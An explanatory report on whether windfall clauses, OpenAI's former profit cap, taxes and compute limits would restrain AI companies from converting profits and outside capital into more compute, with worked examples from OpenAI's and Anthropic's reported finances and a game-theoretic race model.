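# Policy and contractual limits on converting AI profits into more compute

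## How do AI profits become compute, and where could a rule interrupt the process?

AI companies train and run their models on *compute*, which here means specialised chips and the large data centres that house them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell access to their models and spend much of what they earn on more compute. They earn more by using it to serve more customers and train better models. This report calls this cycle the *reinvestment loop*.

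Many laws, contracts and voluntary commitments affect some step in the loop that turns AI profits into more compute. Governments tax profits and police mergers. Cloud suppliers write conditions into their contracts. OpenAI once capped what its investors could earn, some labs have promised to pause in certain circumstances, and researchers have proposed licences and permits for large amounts of hardware. Most of the people who designed these instruments wanted to share wealth, protect competition or check that models are safe, rather than slow the purchase of chips. That leaves open whether the instruments would hold back a company whose compute is growing fast. This matters most for the *leader*, the company that has the most compute and adds to it faster than its rivals do.

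### From revenue to chips and back

The loop starts with revenue from customers, who pay a monthly subscription or a metered price for the text that a model reads and writes. The company uses this revenue to pay its running costs, including inference, the compute that answers customers' requests. In 2025 OpenAI kept about 33 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct costs of its service, down from 40 cents a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). The share fell because demand exceeded OpenAI's plans and it had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice. OpenAI still had to fund research and the training of new models from those 33 cents or from outside money.

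Operating profit can go to the owners or back into the business. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), a formal treatment of self-improving AI, writes operating profit as Π and divides it into a reinvested share *s* and a payout share 1 − *s*. If Π is $10 billion and *s* is 0.8, the company has $8 billion for chips, power and other inputs. Turning that money into compute takes time. In the model, orders join a backlog, suppliers deliver at a limited rate, and prices rise as buyers order more.

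A company can buy chips or rent them, and Anthropic has mostly rented. Its capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings) was $482 million in the first half of 2026, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). Its bill for compute and infrastructure over the same months was $8.95 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Anthropic has now begun to buy some chips and install them in data centres that other companies operate. So a limit that counted only owned hardware would have missed nearly all of Anthropic's compute until very recently.

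*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes three uses of new compute: experiments, training, and running finished models. Only running finished models brings in money directly. Experiments and training bring it in later, if they produce a model that customers prefer. The paper describes the loop for a whole economy, where better AI raises output and output finances more compute, and notes that "output" can also mean the revenue of a single AI firm.

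The final step of the loop, from more AI output to more revenue, is not guaranteed. By Tully's figures, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for every dollar of infrastructure cost in the last quarter of 2025 and about $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, so the loop was running quickly. Revenue growth then slowed. Sales more than doubled in the second quarter, to $11.6 billion, but rose by about 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion. That is still very fast, but Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand is nearing saturation, in which case the company could struggle to pay for compute it has already ordered.

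### Four measures of income

People speak loosely of "AI profits", but each limit applies to some particular number in a company's accounts, and the numbers can differ wildly. Take an invented lab with revenue of $100 million in a year and running costs of $60 million. On the first day of the year it also receives chips that cost $50 million and will last five years. It pays the supplier $35 million now and owes the other $15 million until next year. Leaving out interest and tax payments, its accounts look like this:

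| Measure | Calculation ($ million) | Result | What a 20% charge would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | sales to customers | 100 | 20 |
| Free cash flow | 100 − 60 − 35 | 5 | 1 |
| Accounting profit | 100 − 60 − 10 | 30 | 6 |
| Taxable profit | 100 − 60 − 50 | −10 | 0 |

Free cash flow is the cash the business generates minus its capital expenditure; journalists call it cash burn when it is negative. Accounting profit spreads the cost of the chips over their five-year life, at $10 million a year. The taxable figure is based on a tax code that permits *expensing*, which lets a company deduct the full cost of an investment in the year it makes it. The lab therefore has an accounting profit and a tax loss in the same year.

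If the lab had rented identical chips for $12 million a year, the last three lines would all be $28 million. It would have the same amount of compute, but it would also have taxable income.

Real accounts diverge far more than this. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Most of the loss, $72.4 billion, came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that investors can swap for shares, so their value rose with Anthropic's valuation. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) explains that accounting rules record such an increase as a loss for the company, although it involves no cash payment. The operating loss, which excludes these charges, was $693 million, and Tully puts free cash flow at about $3.45 billion. A levy on free cash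 flow would therefore have collected money from Anthropic in those six months, while a levy on net profit would have collected nothing.

### Compute that profits do not pay for

Even a levy on exactly the right number reaches only the money that a lab earns. OpenAI expects to spend more on compute alone than its entire revenue. A company presentation that the Financial Times saw, as CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) relates, shows revenue rising from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. The five years together come to:

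| OpenAI's forecast, 2026–2030 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 840 |
| Compute and infrastructure | −856 |
| Other spending | −262 |
| Free cash flow | −278 |

The figure for other spending comes from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (2026). The projections are from a private presentation in July, which a person with knowledge of the matter connected with a computing deal, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Sees Burning Through $278 Billion by 2030* (2026). They deserve some distrust for that reason, and because OpenAI's forecasts have changed repeatedly. In early 2025, the company expected to burn about $8 billion in 2026. It raised that forecast to $17 billion later that year and to $25 billion in early 2026. By December 2026 the figure was $45 billion, with another $40 billion expected in 2027, as Dina reported in *OpenAI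 expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (2026). The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but in all of these forecasts OpenAI spends more than it earns for years.

Outsiders have to fill the gap, most simply by buying shares. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and was on course to spend it all by 2028. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it went public in November. Labs and their owners also borrow or lease. SpaceX, which has merged with the AI company xAI, agreed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). OpenAI also plans to use debt markets, though Dina notes that it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

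Suppliers also invest in labs. Amazon, which rents out compute, committed $50 billion to OpenAI in February 2026, and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $30 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. A supplier can also let a lab pay later, as in the invented accounts above, or build capacity based on a lab's promise to rent it. Anthropic has signed seven such contracts worth $630 billion, and Tully reports that it cannot cancel 70% of them by value. These sums are far larger than half a year's free cash flow of $3.45 billion, which shows that compute orders can greatly exceed earnings.

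Outside investment lets a company buy more compute than its current profits would cover, but investors provide that money because they expect profits later. A rule that took a large part of those later profits could therefore shrink the supply of capital long before the company owed anything under it. Even without such a rule, investors will supply only so much. OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion in its autumn funding round, cut the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion, and had received about $11 billion by early November.

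### Where a limit can act

The instruments fall into five groups, according to the part of the process they touch.

| Where the limit acts | Instruments |
|---|---|
| Profit | Windfall clauses (advance commitments to give away a rising share of profits once they reach a set fraction of world output); taxes |
| Investors' returns | Profit caps (ceilings on an investor's total return, with the excess going to a nonprofit) |
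| Deals between companies | Revenue shares (payments of a fixed percentage of revenue to a partner); cloud contracts; competition law |
| Stock of hardware | Ownership limits; licences for large computing clusters; tradable permits to add compute |
| Use of hardware | Compute thresholds (amounts of training computation above which extra duties apply to a model); licences to train; promises to pause |

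Some instruments fit in two rows. A merger authority can block a deal or order a company to sell hardware, and a pause might cover purchases as well as training if its drafters include them.

Each type of rule in the table leaves a different gap. A charge on profit does not cover money raised by selling shares or borrowing. A limit on chip ownership applies no matter who paid for the chips, but it misses rented chips unless the drafters include them. Rules on use let a company keep buying chips. For example, a company barred from training a very large model can still use its chips to run existing models for customers, then spend the revenue on more chips.

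### When a limit binds

A limit *binds* when a company would buy or use more compute without it. Suppose the invented lab wants $50 million of chips. A legal ceiling of $40 million binds, while one of $80 million has no effect, however strictly a regulator enforces it. The same rule can therefore bind one company but not another, or start to bind a company only as it grows. A rule can also fail to bind because something else already limits purchases. If chipmakers have sold out, for example, a tax that leaves the lab with less cash may not reduce the number of chips it gets.

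Four tests help to tell whether a limit would bind a fast-growing leader:

1. Does it take effect early enough? On OpenAI's July forecast, a charge on cash surpluses accumulated since 2026 would collect nothing before 2031. By then the company plans to have spent $856 billion on compute.
2. Can the company shrink the quantity that the limit measures? The invented lab wiped out its taxable profit by buying chips, which is the very thing a limit on reinvestment would be there to discourage. Revenue is harder to shrink, though a company may be able to book sales through an affiliate.
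3. Does it lower the growth rate, or cause a one-off loss? A single $10 million fine costs the lab $10 million of chips, after which it grows about as fast as before from a slightly lower base. A charge that takes a fifth of its investment money every year slows it every year, and by how much depends on the revenue that each dollar of compute brings in.
4. Does it survive renegotiation, and can anyone enforce it? Two companies can rewrite a contract whenever both want to. A company can withdraw its own promise unless some outsider has the standing, and the will, to hold it to its word.

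A limit has to pass all four tests. For example, a strict and enforceable rule that starts in 2035 would do little about chips a lab orders in 2026.

### Whether to interrupt the loop at all

The main worry is that one company could outbid everyone else for hardware. Chip supply grows slowly, so a leader's large orders push prices up, and buyers with less money get fewer chips. Their models fall behind and their sales suffer, so they have less to bid in the next round of orders.

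Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks a similar question about states. It considers whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow all the others economically and so gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. The post describes itself as speculative. The argument is harder to make for a company. To own more compute than everyone else combined, a firm would have to account for a large share of the world's spending on computers, and governments would hardly do nothing while it got there. Rising prices would also slow the leader. The single-firm loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes a company that can buy more chips without much effect on their price, which cannot be true of a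 company that outbids the whole market. Investors have not settled on one winner so far, either. In March 2026 they valued OpenAI at $852 billion; by December Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion on the stock market, and OpenAI was still trying to close a funding round at $1.25 trillion.

One argument for leaving reinvestment alone is that productive firms have always grown by selling something people want and using the proceeds to make more of it. Fortune (2025) reported an OpenAI spokesman's remarks that November that demand for AI exceeded the available compute and that every dollar of infrastructure spending went to serving users. OpenAI's own forecasts from early 2026 cast doubt on the second claim, since training accounted for nearly $440 billion of the $665 billion it expected to spend on training and running models through 2030. Anthropic's accounts support the argument better.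 Its compute bill fell from 201% of revenue to 55% in a year while revenue grew fourteenfold, so customers were paying for a growing share of the hardware. Under a cap that year, Anthropic would have had to turn some of them away or raise their prices.

Competition also discourages any one company from slowing down. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company's position is that either the whole industry slows down or nobody does, and it expects to lose to its competitors unless AI comes to speed up its own research. A firm has obvious reasons to tell prospective shareholders that it will not hold back alone, but the incentive is real. A rule that covered every company in one country would address competition among them but not competition from abroad. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, was close to a $12 billion funding round in October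 2026.

Whether a limit on one company's chip purchases works depends on its purpose. If the leading company is made to buy fewer chips, other companies will buy most of the ones it gives up. That would help prevent a single company from dominating, but it would do very little to slow AI as a whole, because the same chips would run in another company's data centre. Only a limit on total purchases across all companies would help with that.

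## What would a windfall clause take from a fast-growing AI company?

Under the best-known version of a windfall clause, an AI company would sign a contract now but pay only in years when its profits exceeded a set share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. No specialist AI lab is near that level. Even if OpenAI met its 2030 revenue forecast and all of that revenue were profit, it would owe about $2.3 billion for that year, compared with the $856 billion it plans to spend on compute over five years.

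The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Windfall Clause* traces the idea to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A short conference paper, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), described a windfall as profit that a firm could not earn without an economically transformative breakthrough in AI. The full proposal, *The Windfall Clause* by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), set the threshold at annual profit of at least 1% of gross world product.

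*The Windfall Clause* proposes a way to share the gains from AI. It warns that AI might leave many people unable to earn a living, while most of the profit goes to the shareholders of a few firms. A national tax would mainly help the citizens of the country that levied it, so the paper proposes a contract whose proceeds could go to people anywhere. The contract is not meant to restrain a company's growth. It is intended to let signatories stay competitive without cutting reinvestment to "unacceptably low levels", and an endnote mentions future accounting rules that would let firms reinvest without a penalty.

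### When the payments start

The schedule works like income tax brackets, in that each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. With world output at about $120 trillion a year, a round figure at market exchange rates, it looks like this:

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Rate on profit in the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
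| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues offer these numbers as an illustration and expect a real clause to differ. They include the 1% bracket partly for legal reasons, since small early payments would be evidence that the company meant the contract to bind it. These payments would also give both sides practice before the sums became large.

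The first payment falls due on the first dollar of profit above $120 billion. Three examples show how slowly the bill grows after that, and how sharply it rises once profit passes $1.2 trillion:

| Annual profit | Calculation | Payment | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 1% of $80 billion | $0.8 billion | 0.4% |
| $1 trillion | 1% of $880 billion | $8.8 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.4 trillion | 1% of $1.08 trillion, plus 20% of $1.2 trillion | $250.8 billion | 10.5% |

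Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 is $67 billion, a little over half of the threshold before subtracting any costs. OpenAI expected $36 billion for 2026, less than a third of the threshold. If all of the $350 billion that OpenAI forecasts for 2030 were profit, the clause would take 1% of the $230 billion over the threshold, which is the $2.3 billion mentioned above. The true figure would be lower, because OpenAI will have costs and the threshold rises with the world economy.

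A larger company might start paying sooner. The schedule counts all of a signatory's profits, not only those from AI, so Google's parent company, Alphabet, would have to include its advertising profits if it signed. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues could name only one company above the first threshold, the oil producer Saudi Aramco. Apple's 2018 profits, at about 0.06% of world output, fell below it. But crossing the threshold changes little, since the 1% then due is roughly what a typical large American company already gives to charity.

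A payment of $251 billion a year, by contrast, would buy an enormous number of chips. But by then the company would be earning the equivalent of 2% of world output, and it would still have more than $2.1 trillion left after the payment, before tax. That is very late to start charging a company if the aim is to keep it from outbidding everyone else for hardware.

### What counts as profit

The proposal defines profit as income before income taxes, which is accounting profit. Research salaries and rented compute therefore reduce it immediately, while purchased chips reduce it gradually as they depreciate.

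Suppose a hypothetical company has $350 billion left each year after the cost of serving its customers. If it spends $50 billion on research and nothing on expansion, it reports a profit of $300 billion and pays $1.8 billion under the clause. If it raises research spending to $250 billion, including rented chips for training, its profit falls to $100 billion and it pays nothing.

Buying the chips gives the same result more slowly. Suppose the company keeps research at $50 billion and buys $200 billion of chips every year, deducting the cost of each batch evenly over its five-year life. In the first year it deducts $40 billion for the chips, so it reports $260 billion of profit and pays $1.4 billion under the clause. Each year another batch adds $40 billion to its deductions. By the fifth year its profit is down to $100 billion and the payments stop.

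The same effect is larger in the 20% bracket, where an extra dollar of research reduces the year's payment by 20 cents. The company will eventually owe a share of any profit the research produces, but it can keep deferring that payment as long as it keeps expanding. So the clause gives a company near the end of a profitable year a mild reason to spend more on training, which a limit on reinvestment is meant to discourage.

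O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a badly designed clause could lead companies to make unnecessary capital expenditures to keep their profits down. They propose avoiding any sudden jump in the total payment, so that a company always keeps more money by earning more. This removes the reason to waste money, but it does not affect spending that the company expects to be worthwhile, which for a leading lab includes most of its compute.

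If a windfall clause defined profit as income before tax, the non-cash charge behind most of Anthropic's net loss in the first half of 2026 would count against profit. A lab could therefore be doing well and still report a huge loss to the clause's beneficiaries.

O'Keefe and colleagues mention market value as a promising alternative to profit, because managers cannot easily push it down without angering shareholders. A clause tied to market value could apply much earlier, while the company was still building up its compute. Anthropic's market value of about $1.4 trillion in December 2026 was already 1.2% of annual world output. They note that a company might then have to pay in a year without profits. That is a serious flaw in a charitable pledge, but a charge meant to slow reinvestment would need a similar feature.

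A clause could also require payment in shares. The company would give up no cash and could buy as many chips that year as it could have without the clause, but existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company.

### Where the money goes

The company would pay a *distributor*, a separate body that passes the money on. O'Keefe and colleagues describe three possible distributors. One is an expert fund that makes grants to the projects that do most for human welfare. Another is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third, an "AI for Good Fund", would pay teams to use AI on problems such as disease and poverty.

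The choice of recipient matters to someone who wants to restrain compute. The AI for Good Fund could spend its money on compute and on access to existing AI systems, so some of the payment would return to the industry as revenue. The proposal also considers letting the company make part of its contribution in kind, if the fund asks for it. The trust might buy the company or its assets, which would return money to the company's investors. A cash grant for malaria prevention would not return money to the industry or its investors, though the clause would then take money out of the reinvestment loop only as a side effect.

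Writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, doubts that the distributor would be independent in practice. Larks expects managers to decide where the money goes, or at least to choose the people who decide. The clause would then take profits from a broad group of shareholders and give the chief executive a vast budget for favoured causes. This would make the executive more eager to win the AI race and more alarmed by the prospect of a rival winning.

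One example in the discussion under the post is a chief executive who owns 10% of a company and so normally gets 10% of the profits. If half the profits go to the clause, the executive gets 5% personally and directs another 50%. The proposed schedule takes less, since 50% is only the top rate. At a profit of $2.4 trillion, the same executive would get about 9% personally and direct another 10.5%, which is still nearly twice the share they would have without the clause. One commenter objected that all three sketches put the money beyond the company's control, and Larks answered that management would probably have great discretion over how any real trust was set up. The worry about executives' influence seems fair for a vague clause, but much weaker for one that names its recipients in advance, which is Larks's main suggested fix.

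### Would rival firms sign, and stay?

A company that signs a windfall clause alone might put itself at a disadvantage. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses game theory to examine whether competing firms would join one together, and whether joining would make them more careful. It starts from a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which firms race to build an AI powerful enough to transform society.

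Each firm in the model has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that leaves every firm with nothing, so a firm that chooses less safety is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does.

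How much risk a firm will take depends on how much it minds losing, which is its *enmity*, *e*, in the model. If *e* is 0.5, a firm considers a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster. When all firms know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

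Now add a clause under which the winner donates a share τ of the prize. Firms may care less about the donations than about their own profits, so the model has a second number, *donation enmity* (*d* here). It is 0 if a firm values the donations as highly as keeping the money, and 1 if it thinks them as bad as a disaster. The clause lowers the enmity that matters to

*e* × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*).

A windfall clause lowers enmity because part of the prize goes to the same causes whoever wins. If the winner donates half and *d* is 0.4, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.31. The leader in the example can then raise its safety from 0.40 to 0.64. The prize is worth only 80% as much to the leader, but it is more likely to survive to collect it, so its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.51.

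Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. In their basic case, neither of the two firms yet knows who will be ahead. Both would gain by pledging the entire windfall if donation enmity is at most about 0.4. More competitors, or a closer race, make firms more willing to sign because they then have more to fear from competing without a clause. In the most dangerous cases, firms would sign even if they disliked the donations more than losing.

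The paper also concludes that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead, because firms with full information would, on average, accept a clause at least as readily as firms without that information. The leader might want a smaller pledge but would still prefer the original clause to no clause.

This does not seem to follow for the leader. Under the same equations, a leader with a big enough gap chooses full safety anyway, so the clause costs it money without benefiting it. The paper mentions this case, which arises often. In the basic two-firm case, with enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the gap is at least 0.5 about 56% of the time. If the firms have pledged everything at a donation enmity of 0.4, the leader would rather leave whenever its gap exceeds 0.3, which happens about 72% of the time. With five firms the gaps are smaller, and that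 figure drops to about 44%.

The model supports signing a windfall clause early better than it supports the idea that a company far ahead of its rivals would choose to stay in one. Something else, such as a court, would have to hold the company to the clause.

The model is even less useful for questions about compute. Capability is fixed from the start, so no firm can buy chips to catch up or use its revenue to pull further ahead. The game is played once, and the winner donates only after the race has ended. A smaller prize might make firms less eager to buy compute, but the model can't capture this effect because firms choose only how safe to be. Bova and colleagues list several extensions for future work, including races with more than one winner and repeated negotiation. A version in which firms reinvest their earnings would be at least as useful here.

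### Ways out of the contract

A company with annual profits of $2.4 trillion would owe $251 billion a year, so it could spend a large part of that on lawyers to avoid the payment and still save money. The simplest ways to avoid it would be to move the profits to a subsidiary that had not signed or to move the company's headquarters abroad. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of all its affiliates, wherever they earned them. They would also choose courts with a wide reach and a reliable record of enforcement. The company could not avoid the payment by first distributing everything to shareholders, because corporate law requires it to keep enough to cover its debts, and a binding clause would make the payment a debt.

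A sale is harder to deal with, because a lab could sell its technology to a company that has not signed the clause and leave the buyer to earn the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit. The seller would have no reason to accept less than the technology was worth, so the distributor would lose nothing. This works if everyone knows what the technology is worth. If a lab sold early for $1 trillion, while buyers still had doubts, it would pay $8.8 billion once. Had it kept the technology and earned $2.4 trillion a year, it would have owed more than 28 times as much every year.

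*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, explains why a court might not help in that situation. English courts normally award damages for a broken contract, but they ignore losses that amount to "remote speculation". A judge might well treat an AI company's future share of world output as that speculative until shortly before the company reached it. A court can sometimes order a company to keep its promise instead, but not if the company broke the promise by selling to a buyer who acted in good faith and would have to break that contract to comply.

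The company could then treat breaking the contract as a business decision. If it expected a 60% chance of losing in court, and losing meant paying only what it already owed, refusing to pay the $251 billion would save it about $100 billion a year on average, minus legal costs. The post suggests letting a panel of experts set the damages and requiring payment in a special class of shares, which courts are more willing to enforce. It also says that neither is foolproof, since a company would, for example, try to appoint experts who doubted that a windfall was possible.

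The analysis covers only England, and its author, who stopped work on the project in 2023, recommended getting a barrister's opinion. O'Keefe and colleagues are more confident about American law. They argue that the contract would be binding because the distributor would take on duties in return, and that a court would be reluctant to take money from innocent recipients. They concede that a company this rich would be among the most powerful actors in the world and might corrupt or intimidate the people enforcing the contract. They suggest requiring the company to pay the distributor's legal fees and share any AI that would give the company an advantage in litigation.

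The company and the distributor could also agree to change the contract, and a distributor with friendly managers might release the company from its obligation. One of the proposal's sketches includes a "contract plaintiff", an outsider with the right to sue the distributor's managers if they neglect its purpose. The proposal would also let a company ask an independent body to allow a well-designed global tax to replace the clause. Without some such arrangement, the company could owe too much under the tax and the clause combined. Larks points out that the clause applies to profit before tax, while American law limits the deduction for corporate gifts, so a high enough tax rate and the clause could together take more than 100% of additional profit.

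Investors can avoid a windfall clause by putting their money into a rival that has not signed one. Of the objections to the clause, this one bears most directly on compute, given how much labs rely on outside capital. O'Keefe and colleagues call it a valid concern. Their best answer is to give shares or options to the body that distributes the windfall, and let the company sell new investors preferred shares with first claim on any windfall. That would protect the company's ability to raise money for chips, which suits a plan for sharing wealth but would defeat a plan for slowing reinvestment.

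### Why a board could sign, and whether any has

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must act in the company's interest and courts expect charitable gifts to be reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day of signing, even if an eventual gift of $251 billion seems unreasonable. They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company had recently been worth about $100 million. The options later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, but they were worth far less when Facebook granted them. Shareholders would have about three years from the signing to challenge the clause, and they would probably lose, because directors could point to benefits such as goodwill and easier recruitment.

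No AI company is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. In 2023 Larks knew of no firm that had backed such a pledge with a legally binding trust. The closest measure a leading lab has adopted is OpenAI's former cap on investors' returns, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite as a precedent.

A windfall clause has probably become harder for a company to sign since 2020. In the proposal's example, a company has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, that promise costs about $649 million in 2010 dollars, around 60% more than the largest American corporate donor gave in 2015. That is a lot for a charitable pledge, but a rich company could defend it. If a board instead believed it had a 10% chance of owing the same amount, starting in ten years, the cost would rise to about $170 billion, equal to 12% of Anthropic's market value in December 2026.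 The board would have trouble presenting that to its shareholders as a reasonable gift.

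## Did OpenAI's profit cap restrain its spending on compute?

OpenAI's profit cap did not limit how much the company could spend. From 2019 to 2025, it limited how much each investor could eventually take out, and OpenAI could use whatever money stayed in the company to buy compute. The cap may still have slowed purchases indirectly, because capped returns give investors less reason to put money in, but the evidence for this is suggestive at best.

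OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. By 2019 its leaders wanted to grow much faster than they had planned, and OpenAI (2019) gave compute as a main reason for adopting a capped-profit structure. The lab expected to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. In October 2019 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would probably "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised" (Vanian, 2019). The cap was therefore part of a plan to buy more compute, and the new structure let OpenAI spend far more than a charity living on donations could. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI spent less than an ordinary company would have.

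### How the cap worked

The nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could take money from investors and give employees a financial stake. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and everyone who invested signed an agreement that OpenAI's charter came before their returns. Each investor also accepted a cap on total returns, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times the investment.

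An investor who put in $10 million would therefore stop receiving money after $1 billion, the example TechCrunch used when the news broke. If this stake carried a right to 1% of all payouts, and the company earned $20 billion a year and paid out all of it, the investor would get $200 million a year and reach the cap after five years. From the sixth year, the nonprofit would get that 1%. Even then, some people worried that a company with such a high cap would end up much like any other AI start-up.

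Much less is public about later investors' terms. OpenAI negotiated each cap separately and expected the multiples to fall as it made progress. Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019, was not part of the first round, and OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's terms to Fortune (2019). A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, cites a 2021 remark by Altman that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investments. The post suggests calling OpenAI a company that tends to negotiate profit caps rather than a "capped-profit company", which seems fair because outsiders know so little about the later deals.

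The post also cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged this change when the author wrote. If the increase compounds, a cap of 100 times becomes about 620 times after ten years, and a cap of nine times becomes about 56. At that rate, an investor below the cap would never reach it if their total returns grew by less than 20% a year.

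### Why the cap missed reinvested profits

The ceiling counted only money that left the company. The investor in the example reaches it once OpenAI has paid out $100 billion in total, whatever the company does with the rest of its profits. Here are three ways of getting there:

| What the company does | Time until the investor reaches the ceiling | Profit spent on compute by then |
|---|---|---|
| Earns $20 billion a year and pays out everything | 5 years | $0 |
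| Earns $20 billion a year and reinvests everything for five years, then earns $40 billion a year and pays out everything | 7.5 years | $100 billion |
| Earns $20 billion in the first year, doubles its profit every year and always reinvests 80% | About 4.6 years | $400 billion |

Reinvesting normally delays the point at which the investor reaches the cap, as in the second row, where the investor receives nothing for five years. In the third row, profits grow so fast that paying out a fifth of them brings the investor to the cap slightly sooner than if the company had never reinvested. The cap does not reduce spending on compute in any of these cases. After the investor reaches it, the company can keep reinvesting 80% of its profits, and the only change is that the investor's 1% of payouts goes to the nonprofit.

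OpenAI's investors did not decide whether to reinvest profits. Under the 2019 rules, only directors without a financial stake could vote on payouts. If investors had been in charge, the cap could have discouraged reinvestment, because an investor close to the cap gains almost nothing from further growth and would rather have cash now than more chips. The nonprofit, by contrast, would own everything above the caps, so it had a good financial reason to let the company grow.

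The nonprofit's board could, in principle, have refused to pay for more compute because it thought OpenAI was moving too fast. This power came from its control of the company rather than from the profit cap, and it proved fragile. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, citing a loss of confidence in his candour. Within five days, after pressure from Microsoft and OpenAI's employees, Altman was back and the board was out. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, conclude that commercial interests defeated the mechanism that was supposed to hold OpenAI to its charter. Since the board could not keep Altman out, it would probably also have had trouble cancelling a large compute order that the same people wanted.

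### Did capped returns make capital scarcer?

Suppose an early investor sees a 10% chance that OpenAI will return 50 times the investment and a 90% chance that it will return nothing. The average return is $5 for each dollar invested. A cap of 100 times the investment would not change that average, but a cap of nine times would cut it to 90 cents, and the investor would not invest.

A late investor, by contrast, might have an even chance of tripling the money or losing it all. Each dollar would then return $1.50 on average, and a ninefold cap would have no effect. When OpenAI was worth $500 billion, in October 2025, a ninefold return would have required a value of about $4.5 trillion. So a single-digit cap should have deterred people making long-shot bets more than the investors who later supplied the very large sums.

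Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's unusual structure was nevertheless making it harder to raise money. The strongest sign came from the Japanese investor SoftBank, which agreed in spring 2025 to invest up to $40 billion but could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. That cut could have left OpenAI with much less money for compute.

These investors also objected to the company's layered structure. The nonprofit controlled a for-profit arm, which controlled a holding company, which controlled another for-profit company. Stakes in this structure were unlike the ordinary stock that a company sells when it goes public, and Fortune (2026) described the eventual restructuring as opening the way both to more capital and to a possible stock market listing. OpenAI could have changed the cap and the layers separately, but it changed them together, so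 nobody can tell from the fundraising record how much the cap alone had cost.

Comparing how much OpenAI raised before and after the cap was removed doesn't show whether the cap restrained its spending. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion over several years, mostly under the capped structure, while OpenAI raised many times that in its March 2026 round alone. But by then its revenue had grown enormously, and investors everywhere had become keener on AI. In autumn 2026, OpenAI had to lower its fundraising target even though it no longer had a cap. The cap probably cost it some capital in 2024 and 2025, when the negotiations were hardest, but the amount is a guess.

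### How the cap ended

OpenAI's first plan, in December 2024, would have done much more than remove the cap. It would have created a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also pursue a stated public purpose, and left the nonprofit with no power over it. Not for Private Gain, a campaign against the conversion, describes the nonprofit under that plan as a separate philanthropic body with no explicit connection to AI safety. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, were already looking into the conversion. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

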